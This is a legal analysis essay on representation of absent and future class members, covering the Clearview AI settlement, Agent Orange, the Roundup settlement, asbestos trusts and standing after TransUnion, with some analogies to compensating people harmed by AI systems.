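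This reasoning could continue indefinitely. Workers from 1958 differ in how much dust they breathed, how long they worked and whether they smoked, all of which affect what a claim is worth. Souter acknowledged that "at some point there must be an end to reclassification with separate counsel", but he did not say where. Lower courts have since required separate representation only for a "fundamental" conflict, not a minor or hypothetical one. Hamilton admits that telling the two kinds of conflict apart can take "a deft touch".

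### Ten shares, five shares and one

The Clearview settlement divided its class by residence. Each Illinois resident who filed a valid claim would get ten shares of the fund because of the state's biometric privacy law. Residents of California, New York and Virginia, who had claims under more general laws about privacy or the use of a person's picture, would get five each. Everyone else would get one.

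The fund held no money yet. Clearview would owe the class a sum equal to the value of 23 per cent of its shares as they stood on 6 September 2023, and later investment could dilute that percentage just as it diluted the founders' holdings. Clearview would pay if it sold shares to the public, merged or was sold. A settlement master, a retired judge working on the class's behalf, could also sell the right to be paid or, until 30 September 2027, demand cash equal to 17 per cent of Clearview's revenue since the approval.

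All eight original class representatives refused to agree to this. The lead class lawyers told the judge that the representatives' own attorneys had preferred other strategies. By then the lead lawyers no longer represented any of the eight, because an attorney had left their firm and taken those clients with him. In May 2024, after the parties had agreed on the 23 per cent, the lead lawyers brought in four new representatives, who accepted it. All four came from the states that got ten or five shares. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois mentioned the substitution but did not examine the reasons for it.

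The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, called the substitution a potential "red flag" but cancelled the approval because no representative or lawyer had acted only for the people who would get one share. Each share given to an Illinois resident left less for those people, and everyone who agreed to the split stood to get more than one share. The four representatives also belonged to the nationwide class, which included everyone in the database. Hamilton held that this did not solve the problem, because a person with an Illinois claim cares about her total payment and has no reason to fight for the part that comes from a claim everybody has.

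The district judge had said the shares reflected the strength of each group's claims. Hamilton thought she might well have ranked the groups correctly. The Illinois law allows damages of at least $1,000 and the California law allows up to $750 without proof of loss, while people elsewhere could claim only that Clearview had unjustly enriched itself. But knowing which claim is stronger does not show whether it is worth twice or ten times as much. The retired judge who mediated the settlement explained to the court at length how the parties reached 23 per cent, but did not say how anyone had reached the shares of 10, 5 and 1.

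Hamilton relied on a 2011 copyright case in which a different appeals court rejected a settlement between freelance writers and electronic databases. The settlement paid the least to writers who had not registered their copyrights, and every representative also owned registered works. The judges knew that the unregistered claims were worth less, "but not by how much". The court in *Bartz* avoided this conflict by leaving such owners out of the class, which at least spared them a small share that nobody had negotiated on their behalf.

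### What the ratio was worth

An invented example shows how much money depended on those three numbers. The January 2024 estimate valued the stake at $51.75 million, which leaves about $31.5 million after the lawyers' 39.1 per cent. In the example, 100,000 people file valid claims, with 10,000 from Illinois, 30,000 from the three middle states and 60,000 from elsewhere. If claimants in these groups get 10, 5 and 1 shares each, there are 310,000 shares, worth about $102 each. If they get 5, 3 and 1, there are 200,000 shares, worth about $158 each.

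| Claimant's state | Number of claimants | Payment at 10, 5 and 1 | Payment at 5, 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 10,000 | $1,017 | $788 |
| California, New York or Virginia | 30,000 | $508 | $473 |
| Elsewhere | 60,000 | $102 | $158 |

Both ratios put the three groups in the same order, so both fit the judge's explanation that the ratios reflected the strength of the claims. The second ratio would move about $3.4 million to the 60,000 people outside the four states and raise each one's payment by more than half. Nobody in the negotiations had the job of asking for that money, though the group might not have got it anyway, because the lawyer for Illinois had strong arguments for a wide gap in payments.

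Class counsel had no financial reason to ask either, since their fee would be about $20.2 million under both ratios. Probably no one in the negotiations had a reason to question the first ratio. A class representative's greed is an unlikely explanation for it, because in this example a representative from New York would lose only $35 by accepting the second ratio, and she also stood to receive up to $1,500 for serving.

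A separate lawyer would have cost money, so Souter's warning about endless subdivision matters here. Suppose each extra lawyer took $300,000 from the fund. One lawyer for everyone outside the four states would use about 1 per cent of the money available to claimants, which is reasonable when $3.4 million may depend on the work. A lawyer for each of the 46 other states would use 44 per cent, but Hamilton did not require one for each state. State laws on unjust enrichment differ, but everyone outside the four states wants that group's share to be as large as possible, so one representative can bargain for all of them.

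### Victims with a stake in the company

The appeals court also considered and rejected two objections to the terms themselves. One was that the settlement did nothing to stop Clearview. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports that a bipartisan group of states wanted an order barring the use of class members' biometric data, or at least a way for people nationwide to opt out of the database. Hamilton thought the class had little chance of winning such an order. Only Illinois residents could use the Illinois law, and the ACLU settlement had already secured much of what that law could provide. The objectors could not name one biometric data class action in which a judge had ordered a company to change its conduct because of unjust enrichment. Clearview was very unlikely to agree to give up its business, so the class would have had to win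 a trial, which might have used up the company's money first.

The other complaint was that accepting a payment tied to Clearview's value meant endorsing its business. The two class members who later appealed pointed out in *Objections of Class Members Weissman and Claypool* (Liu, 2024) that the more successfully Clearview collected and sold access to faces, the more they would be paid. They compared the arrangement to settlements that pay in coupons, which courts distrust because the victims must do business with the defendant again to get anything. Wainer, in *Take It at Face Value*, accepts the district judge's legal reasoning but has the same worry. In the example, ignoring dilution, every $100 million added to Clearview's value would give a claimant outside the four states another $45.

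That growth may come from uses the claimants like even less. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a tool that could extend a face search into automated research on a person's online identity, background and associates. If police forces buy it, a settlement like this one would pay more to the people being investigated with it.

Hamilton called the objections "thoughtful" but held that their weight depended on the strength of the class's privacy claims, and the objectors had found no statute that Clearview's current business clearly violated. He wrote that payment in equity is always uncertain, but that a large judgment might have bankrupted Clearview and left the class with little or nothing. The release also appears not to cover claims under future laws, so members could still sue if their state later bans the practice. In a footnote,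 he mentioned a law review article's idea that members with moral objections could sell their shares to other members for immediate cash.

This answers the financial part of the objection well. Almost any payment from a company that stays in business comes from that business, and even cash instalments would have depended on Clearview's sales. But selling a share would not help someone who wants her face out of the database, because the buyer would then profit from the database in her place. The class was also to receive the cash value of shares rather than the shares themselves, so its members would have benefited from the company's growth but had no vote in how it was run. The settlement master had a duty to get them as much money as he prudently could, even if many of them would rather have seen the company shrink.

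Class members who want Clearview to grow and those who want it to close are about as opposed as the owners in *Hansberry*. The court did not require separate representatives for them because it measured their interests by their legal claims. A wish to stop Clearview counted for little without a law that could stop it. A developer that used the idea of adequate representation for decisions about training or deployment would have to depart from the courts on this point, since many of the people affected will have strong objections but no legal claim.

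### Whether class lawyers sell out absent members

Separate lawyers protect the members of a subclass only if those lawyers are loyal to them. Koniak argues that the lawyers in the *Amchem* case were not. At about the time they negotiated for the class, they also settled their existing clients' cases with the same companies, and those clients got better terms. In her view, the companies "bought off" the lawyers by overpaying the first victims in return for cheap and limited liability to everyone who came later. She bases this charge on a comparison of the two sets of terms and does not claim to know of any secret payments. She discloses that she had testified as a paid expert for the settlement's opponents. Her friend and co-author Geoffrey Hazard testified for the other side.

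The lawyers had also defined the class to exclude their existing clients. Raskolnikov reports that Jerry Smith, one of the judges in the Fibreboard case, noted that the settlement there also left out the people who had already sued, which removed those most likely to hear about the deal, watch the lawyers and object. Raskolnikov believes that the unequal treatment of future victims moved the U.S. Supreme Court to act in *Amchem*, though he concedes that the ruling does not expressly rest on it.

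*Ortiz* offers better support for Koniak's explanation. Some of the lawyers for that class had separately settled 45,000 claims for their own clients, who would be paid in full only if the class settlement succeeded or Fibreboard won its dispute with its insurers. The Supreme Court concluded that these lawyers had a strong incentive to accept any class settlement a judge might approve, even if a better one was available. A lawyer in that position could harm the class while believing the deal was good, so the incentive does not show that they betrayed anyone deliberately. Koniak proposes that no lawyer should represent two classes against the same defendant at the same time. This rule would be easier to apply than the usual inquiry into a lawyer's reputation and experience, and a judge would not have to decide what the lawyer was thinking.

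Defenders of class lawyers reply that absent members would otherwise get nothing. This is a good argument for most of the people in Clearview's database. The mediator reported that some lenders had a prior right to Clearview's technology, so they would have been paid first in a bankruptcy. A person in Ohio had a speculative claim that no lawyer would take on as an individual case, and $102 was better than such a claim. Clearview's class counsel would also be paid only when the class was, which gave them a reason to seek a larger total.

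The original representatives may have been no more loyal to the class. According to the lead lawyers, whose account is not neutral, the original representatives' attorneys proposed, among other alternatives, settling for an order against Clearview and using all the available cash for legal fees. Others were to keep fighting even if it bankrupted the company, or to pursue the businesses that had used the database.

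The argument is much weaker in *Amchem*. A healthy insulation worker who later developed cancer would have had a valuable claim that many lawyers would have accepted, and the settlement took it away. But his right to sue was less secure than it looked in 1997, because two of the twenty companies, Armstrong World Industries and United States Gypsum, were bankrupt by the end of 2001.

Absent members may receive nothing even when they have lawyers. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Google Privacy Deal With No Class Payouts* describes a settlement over location data in which Google would pay $62 million to the plaintiffs' lawyers and outside organisations and nothing to individual members. A divided appeals court upheld it because paying all members directly was "infeasible". The organisations may do useful work on privacy, but the members themselves are left in much the same position as if there had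 been no case.

The Clearview lawyers' share was also large, at 39.1 per cent. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia called this well above the normal fee. The district judge answered that courts in her circuit had often approved 30 per cent or more, but the highest award she named was 38 per cent. Mealey's *Attorney Fees Clarified In Clearview Settlement While Objectors Appeal* (2025) reported that she amended her judgment that May to make clear that she had approved the fee.

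### Back to the negotiating table

The appeals court did not tell the parties what to agree on next. Public Citizen, whose lawyers represent the two objectors, lists no step in the case after the 13 July 2026 ruling, and the parties do not appear to have announced new terms by early December.

If they return with a similar deal, the people outside the four states will need their own representative and lawyer, and the district judge will have to ask why the original eight refused. She must also look at Clearview's revenue herself, because only the mediator and the class's lawyers had seen the company's finances when she approved the first deal. Clearview would have needed about $304 million in revenue between the approval in March 2025 and the deadline in September 2027 for the cash option to match the estimated value of the stake.

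Waiting hurts the people who won the appeal because the cash option counts revenue only from the date of approval. If the parties kept the old deadline and a judge approved a new settlement in March 2027, the class could claim a share of about six months of revenue instead of thirty. A better ratio would then give people outside the four states a larger part of a smaller sum, unless their new lawyer also persuaded Clearview to move the dates.

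## People who do not yet know they will be harmed

The people outside Clearview's four favoured states had a weak claim, but it already existed, and a lawyer could have argued about its value. It is much harder to bargain for people who have handled something dangerous and still feel well, because a few will fall ill decades later and nobody knows in advance which ones.

Justice Ginsburg doubted in *Amchem* that any notice could be good enough for people who do not yet know they will be harmed. Suppose a gardener has a one in 1,000 chance of getting cancer from a weedkiller, and her lawsuit would then be worth $200,000. While she is healthy, her right to sue is worth about $200, which might not buy an hour of a lawyer's time. She has no good reason to study a settlement notice or leave the class. If she later gets the cancer, ignoring the notice will have cost her $200,000. A million gardeners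 like her would together hold rights worth $200 million, and a company could end nearly all of those rights without receiving any complaints.

So the right to opt out, which the Supreme Court firmly defended in *Eisen*, is nearly useless to healthy people. American courts faced the consequences in a long dispute over Agent Orange.

### A fund that closed after ten years

Between 1961 and 1971, American and South Vietnamese forces sprayed herbicides over Vietnam to strip forests and destroy crops. The most common, Agent Orange, contained traces of dioxin, a toxic by-product of its manufacture. Veterans who blamed it for their illnesses began suing the manufacturers in the late 1970s. *Stephenson v. Dow Chemical Co* (2001), an opinion from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, recounts what followed.

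Judge Jack Weinstein certified a class of American, Australian and New Zealand service members and their families, and gave them until 1 May 1984 to leave it. The companies settled for $180 million on the eve of the trial, which was due to start on 7 May, so the deadline passed before members had any terms to consider. The agreement expressly covered people who were not yet ill.

Most of the Agent Orange settlement money went to veterans with long-term total disabilities and to the families of those who had died. Applicants had to show that the veteran had been exposed and that the death or disability was not mainly caused by an injury such as a wound or accident, but they did not have to prove that Agent Orange caused it. The fund paid about 52,000 people an average of $3,800 each. Roughly $52 million of this was for deaths and disabilities that occurred after the settlement, so the negotiators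 had provided for some future claimants. But the fund paid nothing for a death or disability after 31 December 1994, even though people who fell ill later had also given up their claims.

Weinstein defended the cut-off in 1991, when veterans who had fallen ill since the settlement tried to sue. He thought that, given the veterans' ages and the time these diseases take to develop, almost all valid claims would emerge by the end of 1994. This was a poor forecast, because a soldier who was 20 in 1968 was only 46 when the fund stopped covering new illnesses, and most cancers appear after that age.

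The appeals court upheld Weinstein's decision in 1993. It saw no need for a separate subclass because the fund would pay these veterans. It also thought that individual notice to people unaware of an injury "would probably do little good". That is true, but it is an odd reason for binding them, because people who cannot use notice to protect themselves depend even more on whoever negotiates for them.

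The parties had kept back $10 million of the fund in case veterans sued the companies in state courts. Weinstein considered this reserve unnecessary, so shortly before the 1993 ruling the money went to a grant programme for agencies that helped veterans and their families.

Joe Isaacson had worked at an air base for planes that sprayed the herbicides. Doctors diagnosed him with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, in 1996. Daniel Stephenson, who had served on the ground and as a helicopter pilot, learned in February 1998 that he had multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. By then the fund had paid out all its money. Isaacson sued in a New Jersey state court in August 1998, and Stephenson sued in Louisiana six months later, at first without a lawyer. Both cases came before Weinstein, who dismissed them because the men had belonged to the class.

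### Attacking a settlement years later

Stephenson was healthy in 1984, so he could hardly have objected to the settlement then. He later made a collateral attack, arguing in a new lawsuit that the old judgment did not bind him. He did not ask the court to cancel the settlement or take money back from anyone.

People ordinarily cannot litigate the same claim twice, but this rule covers only those who took part in the first case or were properly represented in it. That is why the first Chicago judgment did not bind Carl Hansberry. The Second Circuit decided that Stephenson and Isaacson were not bound by the earlier judgment in their case either, because the class representatives had given up every future claim and let the fund close without providing for anyone who fell ill after 1994. Under *Amchem* and *Ortiz*, the court concluded, this was not adequate representation. It said the notice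 had probably been inadequate too.

The companies replied that there was no conflict inside the class because all the claims were equally hopeless. The court answered that a person with a bad case can still be entitled to a representative. The companies had a better argument about finality. FindLaw's *United States Supreme Court Hears Challenge to Twenty-Year Old Agent Orange* notes that courts had already ruled twice on whether future claimants were adequately represented, and higher courts had upheld both rulings. If another court can disagree seventeen years later, a defendant can never be sure that a settlement has ended its liability, and the next defendant will offer sick people less.

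The court answered that the earlier rulings concerned only people whom the fund could still pay. No judge had asked who represented the veterans who would fall ill after it closed. The decision is therefore narrower than it first appears. It lets people reopen the question of representation when the first court overlooked their group, but a later challenge is much harder if a judge examined the group's position carefully at the time. Some courts are stricter. The federal appeals court for the western states held in 1999 that a later court should check only whether the first one followed proper procedures. Gordon (2023) compares *Amchem* and *Stephenson* and discusses more recent decisions that use the same reasoning as the Second Circuit.

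Finality matters, and the companies could have gotten more of it by paying for a fund that lasted as long as the veterans were likely to keep falling ill. That would have cost more or meant smaller payments in the early years, but somebody acting only for the healthy veterans would have asked for it.

The U.S. Supreme Court took up the case in 2003. Hundreds of thousands of class members had not been ill when the settlement was approved, according to Peterson and Wolfman (2003), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae Public Citizen in Support of Respondents*. At the hearing, Justice Ginsburg seemed to doubt that a class judgment could ever bind a person without symptoms, who had no injury and so no right to sue when the class settled. One justice did not take part, and the others split four to four. The tie left the lower court's ruling in place, so Stephenson could continue his case, but it set no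 national precedent. The Court sent Isaacson's case back for a decision on whether it belonged in federal court.

Fourteen more families joined them, and all sixteen lost. The Second Circuit held in *In re "Agent Orange" Product Liability Litigation* (2008) that the government contractor defence barred their claims. The defence protects a company that made a product to the government's specifications and warned the government of any dangers that the company knew about and the government did not. The court had asked both sides whether the 1984 settlement bound the families after all, but decided that it no longer needed to resolve that question. The Supreme Court declined to hear the families' appeal in 2009.

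Winning in 2001 therefore brought the veterans no money. In 1984 they had lost both the right to sue and any share of the fund. The collateral attack restored their right to sue, but that right turned out to be worthless, and the fund was already empty, so no court could give them a share of it. The plaintiffs in 287 cases who had left the class in time also lost in court. The veterans who did best were those who had stayed in the class and fallen ill before 1995.

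### A second chance to leave

A delayed exit right lets class members decide again, when they fall ill, whether to stay in the settlement. Once diagnosed, they know that the settlement concerns them and can compare what it offers with what they might win in a lawsuit.

In *Mass Tort Settlement Class Actions*, Tidmarsh studied five settlements that predate the *Amchem* decision, including the *Amchem* and Fibreboard deals, and found that exit rights varied widely. People with a defective heart valve could leave freely if it injured them, though the settlement offered them an alternative payment to stay. The Fibreboard deal, unlike the one in *Amchem*, put no limit on how many people could leave, but those who left could not seek punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, and their compensation was capped. A revised settlement over breast implants let women wait to decide until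 they knew exactly what they would receive, and a higher proportion of people left it than any of the other four. Those women may have had other reasons to leave, but the result fits the idea that not knowing what they are giving up keeps most people from opting out of the usual settlement.

The best-known example came after this study. About six million Americans took two diet drugs that American Home Products withdrew in September 1997, after doctors linked them to damaged heart valves. A federal judge approved a settlement of up to $3.75 billion in 2000. Users could leave the settlement at the start, as in any opt-out class. They could also leave after a heart scan showed a leaking valve, or later if they developed one of the serious conditions listed in the agreement. Those who left at either later point could sue for compensation but not for punitive damages. In return, the company promised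 not to argue that they had waited too long to sue.

Tens of thousands of people used the later exits. The company, by then called Wyeth, eventually set aside about $21 billion for diet-drug claims. Part of that went to people who had left at the start or never left, so the later exits don't explain the whole increase. But they are a problem for any defendant, because people with strong cases leave and ask a jury for more, while people with weak cases take the scheduled payment. The company then pays full value for the strong cases and more than the weak ones are worth. The judge also ordered an audit of every claim on the fund after finding that some doctors had certified valve damage without a reasonable medical basis.

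A company that knows all this will offer less money, or make the exit narrower. The Roundup settlement did the second.

### The Roundup settlement

Monsanto, one of the companies Stephenson sued, also makes the weedkiller Roundup. Users say its active ingredient, glyphosate, causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer that Isaacson had. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, denies this. About 65,000 claims were pending in March 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Bayer’s $7.25B Roundup Settlement Gets Initial OK From Judge* (2026).

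Bayer had tried to settle with future claimants before, but in 2021 Judge Vince Chhabria, who oversees the federal Roundup cases, rejected the proposal because it did not deal properly with future suits. The new agreement, dated 17 February 2026, went to a state court in St. Louis instead. Judge Timothy Boyer gave it preliminary approval on 4 March and refused other lawyers' request for more time to study it.

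According to the settlement's official notice, *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the class includes people who came into contact with Roundup in the United States before 17 February 2026 and had reason to know it. It excludes, for example, a person who only watched somebody else spray and had no reason to think the liquid was a weedkiller. It also excludes people whose cases were pending before Chhabria, unless they drop those cases and ask to join.

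Four lawyers represent the subclass of people diagnosed by 4 March 2026, and two others represent the subclass of people without a diagnosis by then. Healthy members therefore had the separate representation that the Agent Orange veterans lacked. Monsanto will pay up to $7.25 billion over 17 to 21 years, and both subclasses use the same table of awards. Average awards range from $10,000 for anyone diagnosed at 78 or older to $165,000 for someone under 60 with a fast-growing lymphoma who used Roundup at work. From the fifth year of payments, awards may rise by up to 2.5 per cent a year for inflation. If Monsanto goes bankrupt and stops paying, a separate $1 billion fund is available to the class.

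The most important change since 1984 is that people who have not been diagnosed by the sixteenth annual payment get back all their rights, including the right to seek punitive damages. A gardener who falls ill after the fund closes can sue, whereas the Agent Orange settlement was meant to leave Stephenson with nothing.

Healthy users still had only until 4 June 2026 to leave the settlement with all their rights intact. The notice warned them that the settlement affected their rights "even if you feel perfectly healthy". The warning is clear and prominent, but it does not solve the problem of the gardener with a $200 claim.

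Their second chance to leave comes after a diagnosis, but it is hard to use. A patient must first apply for an award and then ask the administrators to reconsider it. She must also have applied to a special fund for severe cases, such as those involving an organ transplant. Only then can she reject the award and sue, and she cannot ask for punitive damages. She may also leave if the award has not arrived within five years or if the money runs out.

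Patients who leave can also reduce the money available to those who stay. If more than 500 patients reject their awards, Monsanto may reduce its payments whenever one of them sues. The reduction is 1.25 times the rejected award, or 3.75 times if the case comes within 90 days of trial. One patient who rejected $165,000 and came that close to trial could take $618,750 out of the fund. Justice Jackson's reasoning in *Mullane* therefore fails here too, because one patient's lawsuit may leave less for the rest.

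The delayed exit helps only people who find out about it, because a patient who never files a claim loses her right to sue and receives nothing. Somebody who missed the notice in 2026 and gets lymphoma in 2034 must therefore hear about the settlement some other way. She is more likely to hear about it than she was in 2026, because she has a reason to search, she normally has six years to file, and the settlement pays for continuing notice.

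### Doubts about binding healthy people

Chhabria criticised this agreement but could not reject it because it was not in his court. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Judge Has ‘Grave Concerns’ About Missouri Roundup Deal* (2026) reports that he questioned whether a Missouri court could bind people elsewhere who had not yet developed cancer. According to the Miami Herald, he also called the opt-out terms for future claimants unworkable. Objectors tried to move the case to him, but another federal judge sent it back in June because only a defendant may move a case out of state court.

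Courts across the United States must normally respect a Missouri judgment, but they need not do so for people who were denied due process. Chhabria's question could therefore return in the 2030s if a patient sues and argues, as Stephenson did, that nobody properly represented her. Her case would be harder than his because she had her own subclass and lawyers, and a fund that was still open. Her best arguments would be that no healthy person could make a real choice by 4 June 2026, and that the later exit was too narrow to make up for it.

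She might also have few legal claims left. In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Monsanto v. Durnell* that people cannot sue the company under state law for failing to warn that Roundup causes cancer. Federal regulations do not require such a warning, and states may not add labelling requirements. Most of the claims in the Missouri case relied on this failure to warn (Goldfarb, *What Durnell Ruling Means For Mo. Roundup Settlement*). Patients can still argue that the product was badly designed or that the company was negligent, but Bayer has since won a trial on such claims (Martin, 2026, *Roundup Settlement Gains Court Approval*).

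The ruling made the settlement look much better for the class. The lawyers had agreed on the amount in February, when the failure-to-warn claims might still have succeeded, and most people who stayed in the class can now expect more from the fund than from a court. But healthy users appear to have had to choose whether to stay before the ruling came out, so those who benefited from staying were lucky. Goldfarb also argues that *Durnell* leaves open whether the class was put together merely to contain Monsanto's liability.

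Boyer approved the settlement on 20 November 2026. Martin wrote on 1 December that opponents could still appeal. The lawyers will receive $600 million. Lieb (2026), in *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer over claims Roundup weed killer*, reports that the judge called the average payments "fair and adequate", described the total as among the largest in such a case, and saw a risk that Bayer would otherwise have filed for bankruptcy. These findings are good reasons to think the class as a whole got a reasonable price, but they do not show how a person with no illness could have judged whether to stay in the class.

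### The future claims representative

Bankruptcy would have put future Roundup patients under different rules. A company with enormous asbestos debts cannot survive forty years of lawsuits from new patients, but if it spends everything on current patients, nothing will be left for later ones. Krause (2022), writing for the federal appeals court in Philadelphia in *In re Imerys Talc America*, traces the American solution to the 1982 bankruptcy of Johns-Manville, once the country's dominant asbestos producer. The company's bankruptcy plan created a trust to pay present and future victims and barred them from suing it directly.

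Congress wrote this arrangement into section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code in 1994, for asbestos cases. The company puts money and other assets into a trust. The court then issues a channelling injunction, which requires everyone with an asbestos claim against the company, now or later, to take it to the trust, with no right to opt out.

Instead of giving future claimants a way out, the law requires the court to appoint a legal representative for them, usually called the future claims representative. The representative helps negotiate the plan and can object to terms that treat future claimants unfairly. The judge must also find that the injunction is fair and equitable to future claimants. At least 75 per cent of the present claimants who vote must accept the plan, and the trust must be set up so that it can pay similar claims in much the same way, whether they arrive early or late.

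Neither future claimants nor their representative can vote on a plan. Present claimants can, and just over a quarter of those voting can block it, so the company has to please them. The representative's bargaining power comes from the court. The injunction is enforceable only if the judge has appointed a representative, and a well-argued objection from the representative may persuade the judge that the plan is unfair.

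Krause also explains that the representative cannot bind future claimants by agreeing to something on their behalf. Only the court's injunction binds them. By contrast, when a court appoints a guardian ad litem to protect someone unable to act in a case, the guardian's decisions can bind that person.

Present and future claimants also have different interests in how strictly the trust checks claims. People who are ill now get paid faster if there are fewer checks, and they lose little if the trust pays some fraudulent claims, because it is unlikely to run out of money before their turn. People who will fall ill in twenty years need the money to last. The diet-drug audit shows that bad claims are a realistic concern.

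### The payment percentage

Most asbestos trusts cannot pay claims in full. They put a value on each claim and pay the same fraction of it to everyone:

payment percentage = assets ÷ (present claims + expected future claims)

Suppose a trust has assets of 100, present claims worth 80 and future claims that it expects to be worth 120. It should pay 100 ÷ 200, or 50 per cent. Present claimants receive 40, and the remaining 60 pays later claimants 50 per cent as well. (This ignores inflation, running costs and investment returns.)

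If the trust forecasts future claims of only 40, the percentage rises to 100 ÷ 120, or 83 per cent, and present claimants receive about 67. If the future claims then turn out to be worth 120, the remaining 33 pays only about 28 per cent of their value. The table compares these results with the results of a forecast that is too high.

| Forecast of future claims | Present claimants receive | Left in the trust | Later claimants receive if their claims come to 120 |
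|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 83 per cent | 33 | 28 per cent |
| 120 | 50 per cent | 60 | 50 per cent |
| 240 | 31 per cent | 75 | 63 per cent |

Using the lowest forecast shifts almost 27 of the trust's 100 from future claimants to present ones, even though the rule formally treats everyone alike. Present claimants and their lawyers therefore have good reason to prefer a low forecast, and challenging it may be the future claims representative's most valuable work.

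Underestimating future claims does more harm than overestimating them. A trust that expected 240 can raise its percentage later and send early claimants the difference, though for some of them the money will come too late. If it expected 40, it cannot realistically ask thousands of cancer patients to return part of their compensation. A careful representative should therefore argue for a forecast somewhat above the best estimate and for frequent reviews.

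Manville's own trust made the costlier mistake. It opened in 1988 and at first paid claims at their full agreed value. Its planners had expected roughly 100,000 claims over its lifetime, but more than that arrived within about two years. The trust ran short of cash, and a court halted payments in 1990. It reopened in 1995 paying 10% of each claim's value, cut that to 5% in 2001 and raised it to 7.5% in 2008. Someone with a claim valued at $100,000 would have received the full amount in 1989 but only $5,000 in late 2001.

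The Manville bankruptcy failed future claimants even though the court had appointed someone to represent them. Even a loyal representative has to bargain over a forecast of future claims, and that forecast was far too low.

### Who chooses the representative

The company that owes the money often picks the candidate, and it may look for someone who won't ask for too much. Jones Day's *Third Circuit Sets Standard for Appointment of Future Claims Representatives* (2022) notes that the Bankruptcy Code gives little guidance on how to make the appointment.

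Imerys, a group of companies that mined and sold talc, faced more than 14,000 claimants by early 2019. Some months before filing for bankruptcy, it hired the lawyer James Patton as its proposed representative for future claimants and began negotiating with him. Imerys paid his fees, though under his contract he owed loyalty only to the future claimants. After filing, it asked the bankruptcy court to appoint him. The U.S. Trustee, a Justice Department official who monitors bankruptcies, argued that the judge should not defer to the company's choice and should consider other candidates.

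Imerys's insurers also objected, because Patton's law firm had represented two of them in another dispute over who should pay for asbestos claims. The bankruptcy judge asked for more information and appointed Patton after learning that he had never worked on that dispute, that his firm had kept it separate from his work for future claimants, and that the firm had spent only a few hours on it since 2016.

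The appeals court upheld the appointment and set a standard for future ones. Several courts had asked only whether a candidate was "disinterested", meaning roughly that he had no stake in the company and no interest opposed to its creditors. Krause thought that was the wrong test for someone whose job is to represent one side. A future claims representative must be independent of the company and the other parties, have undivided loyalty to the future claimants, and be able to argue effectively for them. A formal conflict of interest does not rule a candidate out if it is unlikely to harm those claimants. Krause declined to tell bankruptcy judges what procedure to follow.

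This standard is better than the old one, but it only partly answers the criticism. It sets out what the judge should look for in a candidate but doesn't require her to consider more than one. The pool of candidates is also small. Krause cites a RAND study of 29 large asbestos trusts, which found seven representatives who each served on at least two of them, and Patton was serving six trusts himself. This experience is useful, since someone who has seen several trusts run short should be better at spotting a low forecast. But a lawyer who depends on companies for future appointments also has a reason to avoid a reputation as a difficult negotiator, and a judge would find that caution much harder to detect than links to an insurer.

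Insurers challenged Patton, but insurers who help pay for a trust usually want it to cost less, which is the opposite of what future claimants need. Krause suspected that they had raised the conflict mainly to delay the plan. No future claimant objected, because people who do not know they will get cancer have no reason to follow talc bankruptcies. If the judge and the U.S. Trustee miss a problem with the representative, probably nobody else will raise it to protect future claimants. I would therefore be wary of treating a lack of objections as evidence that the representative was a good choice.

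### What asbestos had and AI harms lack

If a developer wanted to set money aside for people its model might harm, its own assets would be the only number in the formula it could easily fill in.

An insulation worker usually knows that he handled asbestos, and old employment records may prove it. The Roundup settlement could limit its class to people who had reason to know of their exposure. The same limit would exclude most people whom an AI system affects without their knowledge, such as an applicant whom a model ranked last or a man whose photograph is in Clearview's database. Developers and their customers could reduce this problem by recording when a system contributes to a decision and telling the person concerned. Keeping these records from the start would be much easier than reconstructing them twenty years later.

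Asbestos also causes a recognisable disease, mesothelioma, which is rare and in most cases caused by asbestos. Non-Hodgkin lymphoma is harder to trace to Roundup because it has many causes, so the settlement reduces awards when something else may have caused the illness. Harm from AI can be even harder to recognise, because people lose jobs and loans for ordinary reasons too, and one rejection looks much like another. An arrest that follows a false face match is easier to trace, as mesothelioma is, because police records may show that the face search led officers to the wrong man. But he has to find out that there was a search.

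Forecasting future claims is the hardest part. Specialists who estimate asbestos claims know roughly how many people worked with the material, how long the diseases take to appear and how many people have died of them. Manville's planners had some of this information and were still badly wrong. A new AI model has no such history, and by the time one exists the developer may have replaced the model with another that fails in different ways. With assets of 100 and present claims of 80, if credible forecasts of future claims ranged from 20 to 1,200, present claimants could receive anything from 100 per cent to about 8 per cent of their claims under the formula. A representative for future claimants could argue for the lower figure, but she would have little evidence that it was right, and the people already harmed would want to be paid immediately.

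## Who may bring a claim for people they have never met

A bankruptcy judge can appoint a lawyer for people who do not yet know they will fall ill. Most courts do nothing until somebody sues, and anyone who sues on behalf of strangers must first show that she has standing.

### An injury of one's own

The US Constitution allows federal courts to decide only "cases" and "controversies", and the Supreme Court has drawn three requirements from those words. A plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury of her own, or face one soon. The defendant's conduct must have caused the injury, and the court must be able to remedy it by awarding money or stopping the conduct. Someone who merely has good evidence that a company is breaking the law does not qualify. These requirements are meant to keep judges out of disputes that belong to legislatures.

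The U.S. Supreme Court made clear in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) that a class action does not relax these requirements. In 2011, a California car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after seeing a warning on his credit report that his name might match one on a U.S. Treasury list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion, the credit agency that produced the warning, had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert in their files. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, or about $7,300 each, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million.

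The Supreme Court then ruled 5–4 that most of the class had no right to any of it. According to SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Court, Justice Brett Kavanaugh accepted that 1,853 members had suffered a concrete harm because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. Their injury resembled defamation, which courts have recognised for centuries. The company had not sent the other 6,332 people's reports to anyone in the period covered by the case. Kavanaugh compared them to someone insulted in a letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. Only Ramirez could recover damages on two further claims, which concerned the letters TransUnion sent to consumers.

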